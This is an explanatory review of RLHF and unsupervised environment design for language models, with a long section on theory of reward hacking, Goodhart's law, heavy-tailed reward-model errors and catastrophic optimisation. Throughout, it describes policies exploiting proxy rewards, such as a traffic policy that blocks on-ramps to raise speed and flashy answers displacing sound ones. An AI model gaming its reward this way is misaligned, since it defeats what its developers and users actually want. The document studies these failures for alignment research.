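# RLHF and Unsupervised Environment Design for Steering Language Models: Results and Open Problems

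## How the two methods work

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it act and giving it a numerical score, called the reward, for what it did. Researchers call the program the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible response or action. Training makes actions more likely if they earned more reward than expected and less likely if they earned less. Whoever sets up the training has to decide what to reward the policy for and which situations to train it on.

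Training a policy by reinforcement learning requires deciding what to reward and which situations to train on. Both decisions are easy in a board game, where a win scores 1 and the situations are the positions that come up in play. They are harder for a language model, because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer and there is no natural limit to what people might ask. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) addresses what to reward. People compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward. Unsupervised environment design (UED) addresses which situations to train on. An automatic process picks or builds them based on the policy's current performance, usually favouring those where the policy falls furthest short of what is achievable.

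RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now a routine part of making AI assistants. Researchers first developed UED on mazes, racing games and simulated walkers, and only later applied it to language models. Both methods steer a model by changing what the trained policy tends to do. A policy trained with a flawless reward on a narrow set of prompts may still do something unplanned outside that set, and no amount of variety in the prompts can make up for a bad reward.

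### From human comparisons to a reward

The modern form of RLHF began with robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviours that a person can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or score by formula, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. They showed people pairs of video clips of the policy's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. While people compared clips, a neural network adjusted its reward predictions to fit all the comparisons so far, and the policy kept acting and learning from those predictions.

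Teaching the backflip took about an hour of human time. In the main experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. The reward is learned because reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience with every moment scored, which is too much for a person to do.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took a three-step method that earlier researchers had used for summarising text and applied it to a wide range of requests. They used it to turn GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model at the time, into InstructGPT, whose answers human raters preferred to GPT-3's. The three steps are still the usual way to explain RLHF.

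Supervised fine-tuning comes first, because a pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large pretrained Llama model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produces the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida, executive orders and online gambling law. To fix this, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write good answers and trained the model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model is the starting policy for the steps that follow.

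Next, the model produces several answers to one prompt and a person ranks them. Contractors for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. A reward model then learns from the pairs. It is a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while the largest policy it scored had 175 billion, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

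How does a choice between two answers become a number? Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. The higher-scoring output's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

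Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the person's actual choice. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores that answer 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Minimizing the average loss over many thousands of pairs pushes scores apart where people agree and leaves them close together where people disagree. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person responds at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

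The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 points to every answer to one prompt changes none of its predictions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma that comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt. An answer to a cooking question that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer to a tax question that scores 2.

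The other feature is that a gap measures how reliably people prefer one answer to the other, which is often, but not always, a fair guide to how much better that answer is. For example, nearly every rater will choose a recipe without a glaring misprint over the same recipe with one, so the formula produces a large gap even though the misprint matters little.

### Training the policy without letting it drift

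In the third step, the policy trains against the reward model. InstructGPT used a very simple form of reinforcement learning. The system drew a prompt at random from a fixed set of about 31,000, the policy wrote one answer, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended. This step used no human labels.

The policy does not maximise the score alone. The standard objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

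where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy in training and π₀ the starting policy. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. To compute it, take answers from π, work out log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) for each, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets a price: one more nat of drift has to bring in at least β points of reward to be worth it.

There are two reasons to penalise drift. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the reward model is accurate only on the sort of answers it learned from, so a policy that moves far from those answers will find places where the scores are wrong. This leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that even with perfect scores, the best policy under plain reward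 maximisation puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on a few texts if they tie. A model that can write nothing else has lost most of its use, even if that text is the best one.

With the penalty in place, the best possible policy, call it q, has an exact formula:

q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The formula multiplies the starting policy's probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results.

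The proof takes only a few lines, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out a version for agents that act over many steps. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(q/π₀) + β log Z. Put that into the objective, and for each prompt it becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q)

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The remaining KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals q, so q is the unique optimum.

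To see how β affects the policy, suppose the starting policy gives a bland answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 2 respectively. With β = 1, the good answer's weight becomes 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.74, while the bland one's stays at 0.9. After rescaling, the good answer has a probability of 45%, and the new policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.41 nats. The good answer's probability rises to 86% at β = 0.5 and to above 99.9% at β = 0.2.

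Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. An answer with zero probability at the start therefore has zero probability at the end. Real language models give nearly every text at least a tiny probability, so almost any answer can become likely, but an improbable one needs a much higher reward. For example, an answer that the starting policy produces one time in a million needs a reward about 14β higher to become as likely as one that it produces almost every time. At the optimum, RLHF with a substantial β therefore mostly shifts probability among answers the starting model was already fairly likely to give.

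### PPO, best-of-n and DPO

The formula defines the target but doesn't give a practical way to reach it, because computing Z(x) requires summing over every possible text. Several methods approximate this target or a similar one.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to learn several times from each batch of experience without changing the policy so much that its performance collapses. The current policy generates a batch. For each action, which in a language model means each token (a word or piece of a word), the algorithm estimates the advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. The expectation usually comes from a second learned network, the value function (*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language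 Models*, 2026). PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, but a rule called clipping removes the incentive to raise their probability beyond a set limit. With the common setting of 0.2, an action that had a probability of 0.10 when the batch began gets no further benefit from rising past 0.12. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint.

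The clip limits how far the policy moves from its recent version, but many small changes can still add up to a large one. The KL penalty is based on the policy's total distance from the starting policy, regardless of how many updates produced it. Ouyang and colleagues used both, and also mixed in some ordinary next-word training on web text to keep the policy from getting worse on public language benchmarks.

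In best-of-n, the starting policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This requires no training of the policy but takes n times as much computation per answer. It is simple and works well, and researchers often use it as a yardstick for other methods. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal et al., 2024) proves two limits. By the reward model's scores, the chosen answer beats a fresh answer from the starting policy at most n/(n+1) of the time, because the fresh answer has a one in n+1 chance of being the best of all n+1 answers. The KL divergence from the starting policy is at most log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 16, these limits are 94% and 1.84 nats.

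Beirami and colleagues show that the KL expression, which many earlier papers treated as exact, can be very inaccurate when a few answers carry most of the probability. If a model has only two possible outputs, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the expression grows without limit as n increases. The expression is close to the true divergence when answers are long and varied and n is modest. Plots that compare best-of-n with PPO often put KL divergence on the horizontal axis, so the gap between the expression and the true value affects how one reads them.

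Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same rearrangement as in the proof above, r = β log(q/π₀) + β log Z(x), and substitute it into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels, and with it the quantity nobody could compute. What remains is a loss written in terms of the policy alone:

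−log σ( β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Minimising it makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less so, relative to the starting policy, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. The method needs no reinforcement learning and no sampling from the policy during training.

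In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody judges the new kinds of answer the policy starts to give as it trains. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, kept collecting comparisons as the policy changed, and found that this stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

Lambert describes RLHF as one component of post-training, the work done on a language model after pretraining. It is now used alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checker such as a unit test or an answer key, rather than a model of human preferences, supplies the score.

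### Choosing the situations

All of these methods take the prompts as given, whereas UED starts with a reward and chooses what the policy trains on.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. One of their motivating cases is a robot that has to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. The developer knows that the objects may lie in many different arrangements but cannot list them or say how often each occurs. The usual approach had been domain randomisation, which draws the arrangement at random every time. This takes little computation and is sometimes good enough. But blocks scattered at random on a grid almost never form a maze, so a policy trained this way gets almost no practice at mazes. Jiang (2023) notes in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis on UED, that as the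 space of possible environments grows, random draws can become less likely to hit the ones worth learning from.

In UED, the developer supplies an environment with some parameters left free, such as the positions of the walls, start and goal in a maze. Setting these parameters produces a specific level. A teacher chooses the parameters, and a student, the policy being trained, plays the level and learns from it using an ordinary algorithm (PPO in the experiments of Dennis and colleagues). The teacher then chooses again based on how the student now performs. Formally, a teacher is a function from the student's current policy to a probability distribution over levels. Domain randomisation also fits this definition, with a teacher that returns the same distribution whatever the student's policy.

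"Unsupervised" here means only that nobody specifies the distribution of levels. The developer still defines the reward.

The outcome then depends on the teacher's objective. Suppose there are three possible mazes, A, B and C, and the return (the total reward over one attempt) is always between 0 and 1. The goal in maze C is walled in, so no agent can reach it.

| Maze | Student's return | Best achievable return | Regret |
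|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher that targets the student's weak spots by picking the level with the lowest return will pick maze C. Every possible action there earns zero, so the student can learn nothing and the teacher will keep picking that maze forever. Dennis and colleagues saw this problem in practice when a teacher they had trained to minimise the student's return built mazes with unreachable goals.

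Regret corrects the idea by subtracting the student's return on a level from the best return achievable there. Maze C now scores zero because nobody could do better than the student, and maze A scores low because the student has nearly mastered it. A teacher that maximises regret picks maze B, where the student does badly but could do much better. Domain randomisation would spend a third of its time on each maze.

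If the student then improves to 0.85 on maze B, its regret there falls to 0.05, and maze A now has the highest regret, at 0.1. With thousands of mazes, the same rule produces a curriculum that follows the student's progress without a hand-written schedule. The student is trained to reduce regret. If both the choice of levels and the student's training are optimal, the result is a minimax regret policy, one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. Such a policy comes with a guarantee about success on solvable levels.

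The table's weakness is that I assumed the best achievable returns in its third column. A real teacher has to compute or estimate them.

The example supplies the column of best achievable returns, but a real teacher has to estimate them. In PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues train a second student, the antagonist, on the same levels, and estimate regret as the antagonist's best return minus the first student's average return. If the teacher builds an impossible maze, both students get zero return, so the teacher gets zero reward. But the estimate is only as good as the antagonist, because a solvable maze that neither student solves also scores zero. Jiang's thesis also covers teachers that replay stored levels instead of building new ones, choosing from the levels the student has already met those with the highest estimated learning potential.

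### Prompts as levels

When UED is applied to language models, a prompt or task is the level, the language model is the student, the reward for its answer is the return, and the teacher is whatever picks or writes the prompts. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) build a system on this mapping in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*. One part of the system finds prompts with high estimated regret and writes variations on them, and the other trains on the resulting prompts. The InstructGPT set-up draws prompts at random from a fixed list, which in UED terms is domain randomisation.

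In theory, the two methods fit together fairly well. As derived above, the RLHF objective on a single prompt is β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q), and its maximum is β log Z(x). So if regret includes the KL penalty, the regret on a prompt is exactly β times the KL divergence between the current policy π and the optimal policy q. In the example of the bland and the good answer, with β = 1, regret at the start of training is 0.29.

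The arbitrary constants in a learned reward don't affect regret either. Regret is the difference between two scores on the same prompt, so any constant added to all of that prompt's scores cancels. A teacher that looked for low raw scores would have to compare scores across prompts, and human comparisons don't determine how scores on different prompts compare.

The mapping leaves two practical difficulties unresolved. The first is that nobody knows the best achievable answer to most prompts. A search program can find the shortest path through a small maze, but no comparable program can find the best eulogy or piece of career advice. Ye and colleagues instead sample several of the policy's own answers to a prompt, score them, and take the best score minus the average, or minus the worst when training on answers collected in advance.

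This estimate actually measures how much the policy's answers vary in score. If the policy fails a hard but solvable problem in all eight attempts, the best score equals the average and the estimated regret is zero, as it is for the walled-in maze. Ye and colleagues expect the estimate to get closer to true regret as the policy improves. That seems right for prompts where the policy already gives good answers sometimes, but much less certain for prompts where it never does.

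The other difficulty is that the reward may be learned. In a maze, the reward can depend directly on whether the agent reaches the goal. Ye and colleagues treat their reward model as an oracle that stays fixed throughout training, but a reward model is an estimate fitted to human choices, and it makes mistakes. A teacher that looks for prompts with a large reward gap between the best answer and a typical one will find some where the policy could do far better and others where the reward model wildly overrates an odd answer. The estimated gap doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the policy trains on both.

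The KL penalty limits how far the policy's answers to a given prompt can move, but it does not limit which prompts the teacher chooses. It therefore offers only partial protection, because the teacher can write prompts unlike those in the comparisons used to train the reward model. Collecting new human comparisons on the teacher's prompts would help, as it helped Christiano and colleagues keep up with a changing policy, but each round would take time and money.

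A verifiable reward avoids the need for the learned model. If a task has a known solution and the checker awards 1 for success and 0 for failure, the best achievable return is 1, and regret is the policy's failure rate. This covers many mathematics and programming tasks, but few of the open-ended requests that led people to use human comparisons.

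## What can be proved about optimising a learned reward

A reward model is always wrong about some answers, so the policy trains on a proxy reward r̂ that differs from the true reward r, which represents what people want. Theorists have tried to establish when raising the average of r̂ also raises the average of r. Some results are discouraging and others are encouraging, and which ones apply depends mostly on where the reward model's errors lie and how large they get.

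For a single prompt, a policy's value is its average reward, J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y), summed over all possible answers y. Its proxy value Ĵ(π) is the same sum with r̂ in place of r. For a task with many steps, the sum replaces the probabilities π(y) with visit counts, which record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Value is linear in the probabilities or visit counts, and several of the theorems use this linearity.

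### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set the strictest standard. They call a proxy hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′) and J(π) > J(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward, and unhackable if no such change exists.

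Their example is a robot that can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a set of rooms that scores higher on it is never worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much to the owner.

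Unhackability is much harder to achieve for a language model, which outputs probabilities, than for this robot, which either cleans a room or doesn't. Call a reward trivial on a set of policies if it gives them all the same value. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains an open set (some policy together with every policy close enough to it), then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set rank all of its policies identically. So a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies the same way the true reward does.

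Suppose a prompt has a bad, a fair and a good answer, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The proxy gives them 0, 2 and 2, so it never scores a worse answer above a better one. A policy that gives the good answer 70% of the time and the bad one 30% has a value of 1.4 under both rewards. A policy that always gives the fair answer has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 2, so switching to it from the first policy raises the proxy value but lowers the true one. The same thing happens whenever two linear functions point in different directions, because some step raises one and lowers the other, and an open set of policies leaves room to take that step.

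Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not help, because that set also contains an open set. A KL limit does not help either, because any limit, however small, allows every policy close enough to the starting policy, and those policies also include an open set.

For a finite set of policies, however, non-trivial unhackable proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can rank them correctly, rank them the wrong way round or score them equally, and none of these gives a non-trivial unhackable proxy.

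Strictly speaking, a real language model is a finite case, because computers store its parameters to limited precision and it can therefore represent only finitely many policies. Some non-trivial unhackable proxy almost certainly exists for it, but the existence proof gives no reason to expect that fitting human comparisons would produce that proxy.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim about hackability is well supported, but their theorem does not prove the claim about safety. A proxy that scores the three answers 0, 1 and 3 is hackable, yet its highest-scoring answer is also the best under the true reward. The definition of hackability also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but well on the true reward, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable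 proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In reinforcement learning, it usually refers to the over-optimisation curve, in which true reward rises and then falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the curve geometrically.

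Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and these points fill a convex solid with flat faces. Each reward function is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy in the proxy reward's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, a policy that starts inside the solid improves on both at first. Eventually it reaches a face and can only continue along it. The direction along the face that most increases the proxy reward may decrease the true reward.

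Here is a small case with one prompt and three answers.

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Flashy | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 |

A policy that gives the sound, flashy and useless answers a third of the time each has a true value of 0.53. Steepest ascent on the proxy reward first eliminates the useless answer, which leaves 44% sound and 56% flashy answers and raises the true value to 0.78. After that, the policy can gain proxy reward only by replacing sound answers with flashy ones, so training ends with 100% flashy answers and a true value of 0.60.

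Karwowski and colleagues turn this picture into a stopping rule. Given a proxy r̂, an angle θ and two policies A and B, some true reward within θ of the proxy prefers A to B if and only if

(Ĵ(B) − Ĵ(A)) / ‖B − A‖ < sin θ · ‖r̂‖

The left side is the proxy gained per unit of distance between the two points. On the right, ‖r̂‖ is the length of the proxy's vector, excluding any part that makes no difference between policies. To prove this, suppose the step from A to B makes an angle φ with the proxy. The left side then equals ‖r̂‖ cos φ. A true reward tilted a further θ away from the step makes an angle of φ + θ with it, which exceeds 90 degrees exactly when cos φ < sin θ.

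So a developer who knows an upper limit on θ can stop when the slope drops below the threshold, before true reward can fall. In the example, the angle is 34 degrees and the threshold is 0.42. The slope is 0.75 until the useless answer disappears and 0.14 afterwards, so the rule stops training at the peak.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small grids, trees and randomly generated environments. True reward followed the Goodhart curve, rising and then falling, in 19.3% of their experiments. Their rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule is designed for the worst true reward within θ, and the actual one is usually less adverse.

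The rule would be hard to use on a language model because the angle gives equal weight to every possible text, and nearly all possible texts are gibberish. A reward model could be excellent on sensible answers and still be almost 90 degrees from the true reward.

### Low error on the data, high regret after training

A more natural measure of a reward model is its average error on answers like those it was trained on. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that low training error does not guarantee low regret. The paper uses normalised regret, which is regret divided by the gap between the best and worst achievable values, so it runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

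If a reward model's average absolute error on its data is ε, its error on an answer that makes up a fraction p of the data can be as large as ε/p. Suppose every answer to a prompt has a true reward of 0.9, except for one that appears once in a million answers and has a true reward of 0. The reward model gives this bad answer a score of 1 and scores all the others correctly, so its average error is one millionth. A policy that maximises the score always gives the bad answer, and its normalised regret is 1, the worst possible value.

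For a fixed data distribution that covers every possible answer, a low enough error does guarantee low regret. If every answer makes up at least a fraction p of the data, no single error can exceed ε/p, and the policy that maximises the proxy loses at most 2ε/p in true reward. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ different answers of 100 tokens each, so p is at most 10⁻⁴⁵⁰ and nobody could measure an error small enough for the guarantee to apply. In practice, RLHF relies on the reward model generalising to answers outside its data, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list as one of the method's two basic approximations.

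The KL penalty works well in this example. The bad answer has a proxy advantage of only 0.1 and a starting probability of one in a million, so it stays rare unless β falls below about 0.007. This protection depends on the size of the error.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as the true reward plus an error, r̂ = r + e, and study how often the starting policy's answers have very large errors. The error is heavy-tailed if P(e > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that exp(tx) · P(e > x) grows without limit for every t > 0.

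Suppose the proxy rewards of the starting policy's answers have a heavy tail and a finite average. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target M and any ε > 0, there is a policy with an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the starting policy below ε. If the true reward has a light tail, it can barely change when ε is small, so almost all of the gain in proxy reward is error.

For example, suppose the starting policy gives a flawed response with probability 0.000001, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000. Raising its probability to 0.01 costs

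0.01 · log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

and adds 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to the expected proxy reward. With β = 1, the policy pays a penalty of 0.08 for a gain of 10. Larger errors make the bargain even better, provided they do not become rare too quickly. The next table assumes that an error of size x has a probability of 1/x².

| Error | Starting probability | New probability | Proxy gain | KL cost in nats |
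|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 10 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 0.0013 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 0.00002 |

If the reward error has an exponential tail, a policy cannot make the expected error large while keeping the KL divergence from the starting policy small. For example, if an error of 1,000 has a starting probability of exp(−1000), raising that probability to 0.01 increases the expected error by 10 but adds 9.9 nats of KL divergence.

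The exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also fails when the learned reward r̂ has a heavy tail. The formula's normalising constant Z is the starting policy's average of exp(r̂/β), which is then infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

This theorem proves that bad policies with high scores exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case true reward might grow too. Capping the reward also rules out the problem, but it would distort tasks where extreme outcomes matter, such as trading stocks.

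If r and e are independent, both have light tails, r has no upper limit and r̂ varies continuously, then the true reward of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β approaches 0. For example, if r and e are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy raises the average of each by 1/β, so half of the gain in proxy reward is true reward at every β. True reward rises by 1 at β = 1, with a KL divergence of 1 nat, and by 2 at β = 0.5, with a KL divergence of 4 nats.

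Optimising a proxy can fail when its error is not independent of the true reward, even if the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have none. An extremely high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large positive error. Selecting for increasingly high scores eventually brings the average true reward back to 0, where it started.

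Kwa and colleagues tested which case describes real reward models, using two open ones with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters and tens of thousands of texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for texts to which the larger model would give misleadingly high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but sampling provides little evidence about errors too rare to appear in the sample. Because over-optimisation still happens in practice, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails.

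### A guarantee from correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a much weaker condition than Skalse and colleagues do, requiring only that r̂ and r have a positive correlation c over the starting policy's behaviour. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the starting policy. In one simulation, a few self-driving cars are used to improve traffic flow, with average speed as the proxy for short commutes. Higher speeds and shorter commutes are correlated under normal driving. But a policy trained on speed blocks the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

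Let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the starting policy π₀. For any policy π that never does anything π₀ has zero probability of doing, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / σ ≥ (1/c) · [ (Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀)) / σ̂ − √((1 − c²) · χ²) ]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over answers y drawn from π. With c = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. If c is 0.3 instead, the same proxy gain does not guarantee any true gain, because the lower bound is negative.

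The theorem suggests replacing the KL penalty with λ√χ², where λ = σ̂√(1 − c²). The two penalties differ greatly for rare responses. In all three rows of the heavy-tail table, √χ² is about 10, even as the KL penalty shrinks towards zero. If the flawed response in the first row is of average quality and is the reward model's only error, λ equals 1 and the new penalty is 10, which exactly cancels the proxy gain.

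To set λ, a developer needs c, which they could estimate by having people rate a sample of answers from the starting policy. This is far more practical than measuring an angle over all possible texts. But a sample of 10,000 answers has only a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million flaw. If the sample misses the flaw, the proxy in this example would look perfect and λ would come out as 0. The theorem also requires finite standard deviations, which the heaviest-tailed distributions don't have, and it doesn't guarantee that there is a policy for which the right side is above zero.

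Laidlaw and colleagues tested the KL and chi-squared penalties on a language model, using a larger reward model as the gold reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The score was 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. That difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty, so the case for switching to chi-squared rests more on the theory than on this test.

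The choice of what to penalise mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, slightly smaller doses at each step led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the action probabilities, as RLHF does, did not improve on the starting policy, while penalising changes in the visit counts worked well. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for an agent that takes many actions. For such agents, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement.

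Later work has adopted this more lenient definition. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxy is not hackable in Laidlaw's sense.

### Worse than optimal versus catastrophic

A policy's high regret can come from a harmless failure, such as writing dull poems, or a disastrous one, such as shutting down a power grid. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to prove when the outcome would be disastrous. They consider an agent capable enough to find the best policy for a fixed proxy reward that depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

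Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two levels of true reward. V₀ is the best value a policy can achieve without any information about the world or about what people want. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. V̄ is the value when a highly capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to human wishes. They consider settings where V̄ is far below V₀, because such an agent would rearrange the world for its own purposes. An agent's performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ and V₀.

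They prove that avoiding catastrophe requires

I(r; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

where I(r; r̂) is the amount of information about the true reward contained in the proxy, p is the highest chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of true reward under the unrelated goal. The KL term compares two coins that land heads with the probabilities shown. If V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01, it comes to 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so comparisons alone would have to number in the billions.

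The theorem assumes that what people want is independent of what is achievable, and that the rewards of different outcomes are independent of each other. The second assumption is the weak point because it means that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the bound would often stay just as large, but their extension still allows no generalisation between groups. The bound also counts information from any source, and a reward model built from a pretrained language model already contains information from a great deal of text about what people want. I(r; r̂) could therefore be much larger than we would expect from the number of comparisons.

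The same paper has a positive theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. No matter how few bits the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and KL penalty strength achieves more than V₀, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. So limited optimisation of a crude reward can be useful even where unlimited optimisation would be disastrous. Both theorems concern a reward fixed in advance, but Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward as the agent acts, much as Christiano and colleagues did.

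In a later paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, replace V₀ and V̄ with reference points that are easier to justify. The baseline value V∅ is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. In the building game Minecraft, this could mean a world of randomly placed blocks where a city used to be. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

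V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅

At η = 1 the agent has lowered the value achieved from the baseline to the orthogonal value. In a small grid example the baseline is about 7.8, the orthogonal value is 0 and no policy can exceed 10. An agent that achieves 8 may be well short of the best policy, but people are better off with it. An agent that achieves 7 does harm, though it loses only about a tenth of the difference between the baseline and the orthogonal value. Regret cannot distinguish these cases because it measures the distance from the best policy. Comparing the agent with the starting policy cannot distinguish them either, because a policy that does worse than a good starting policy may still be better than no agent.

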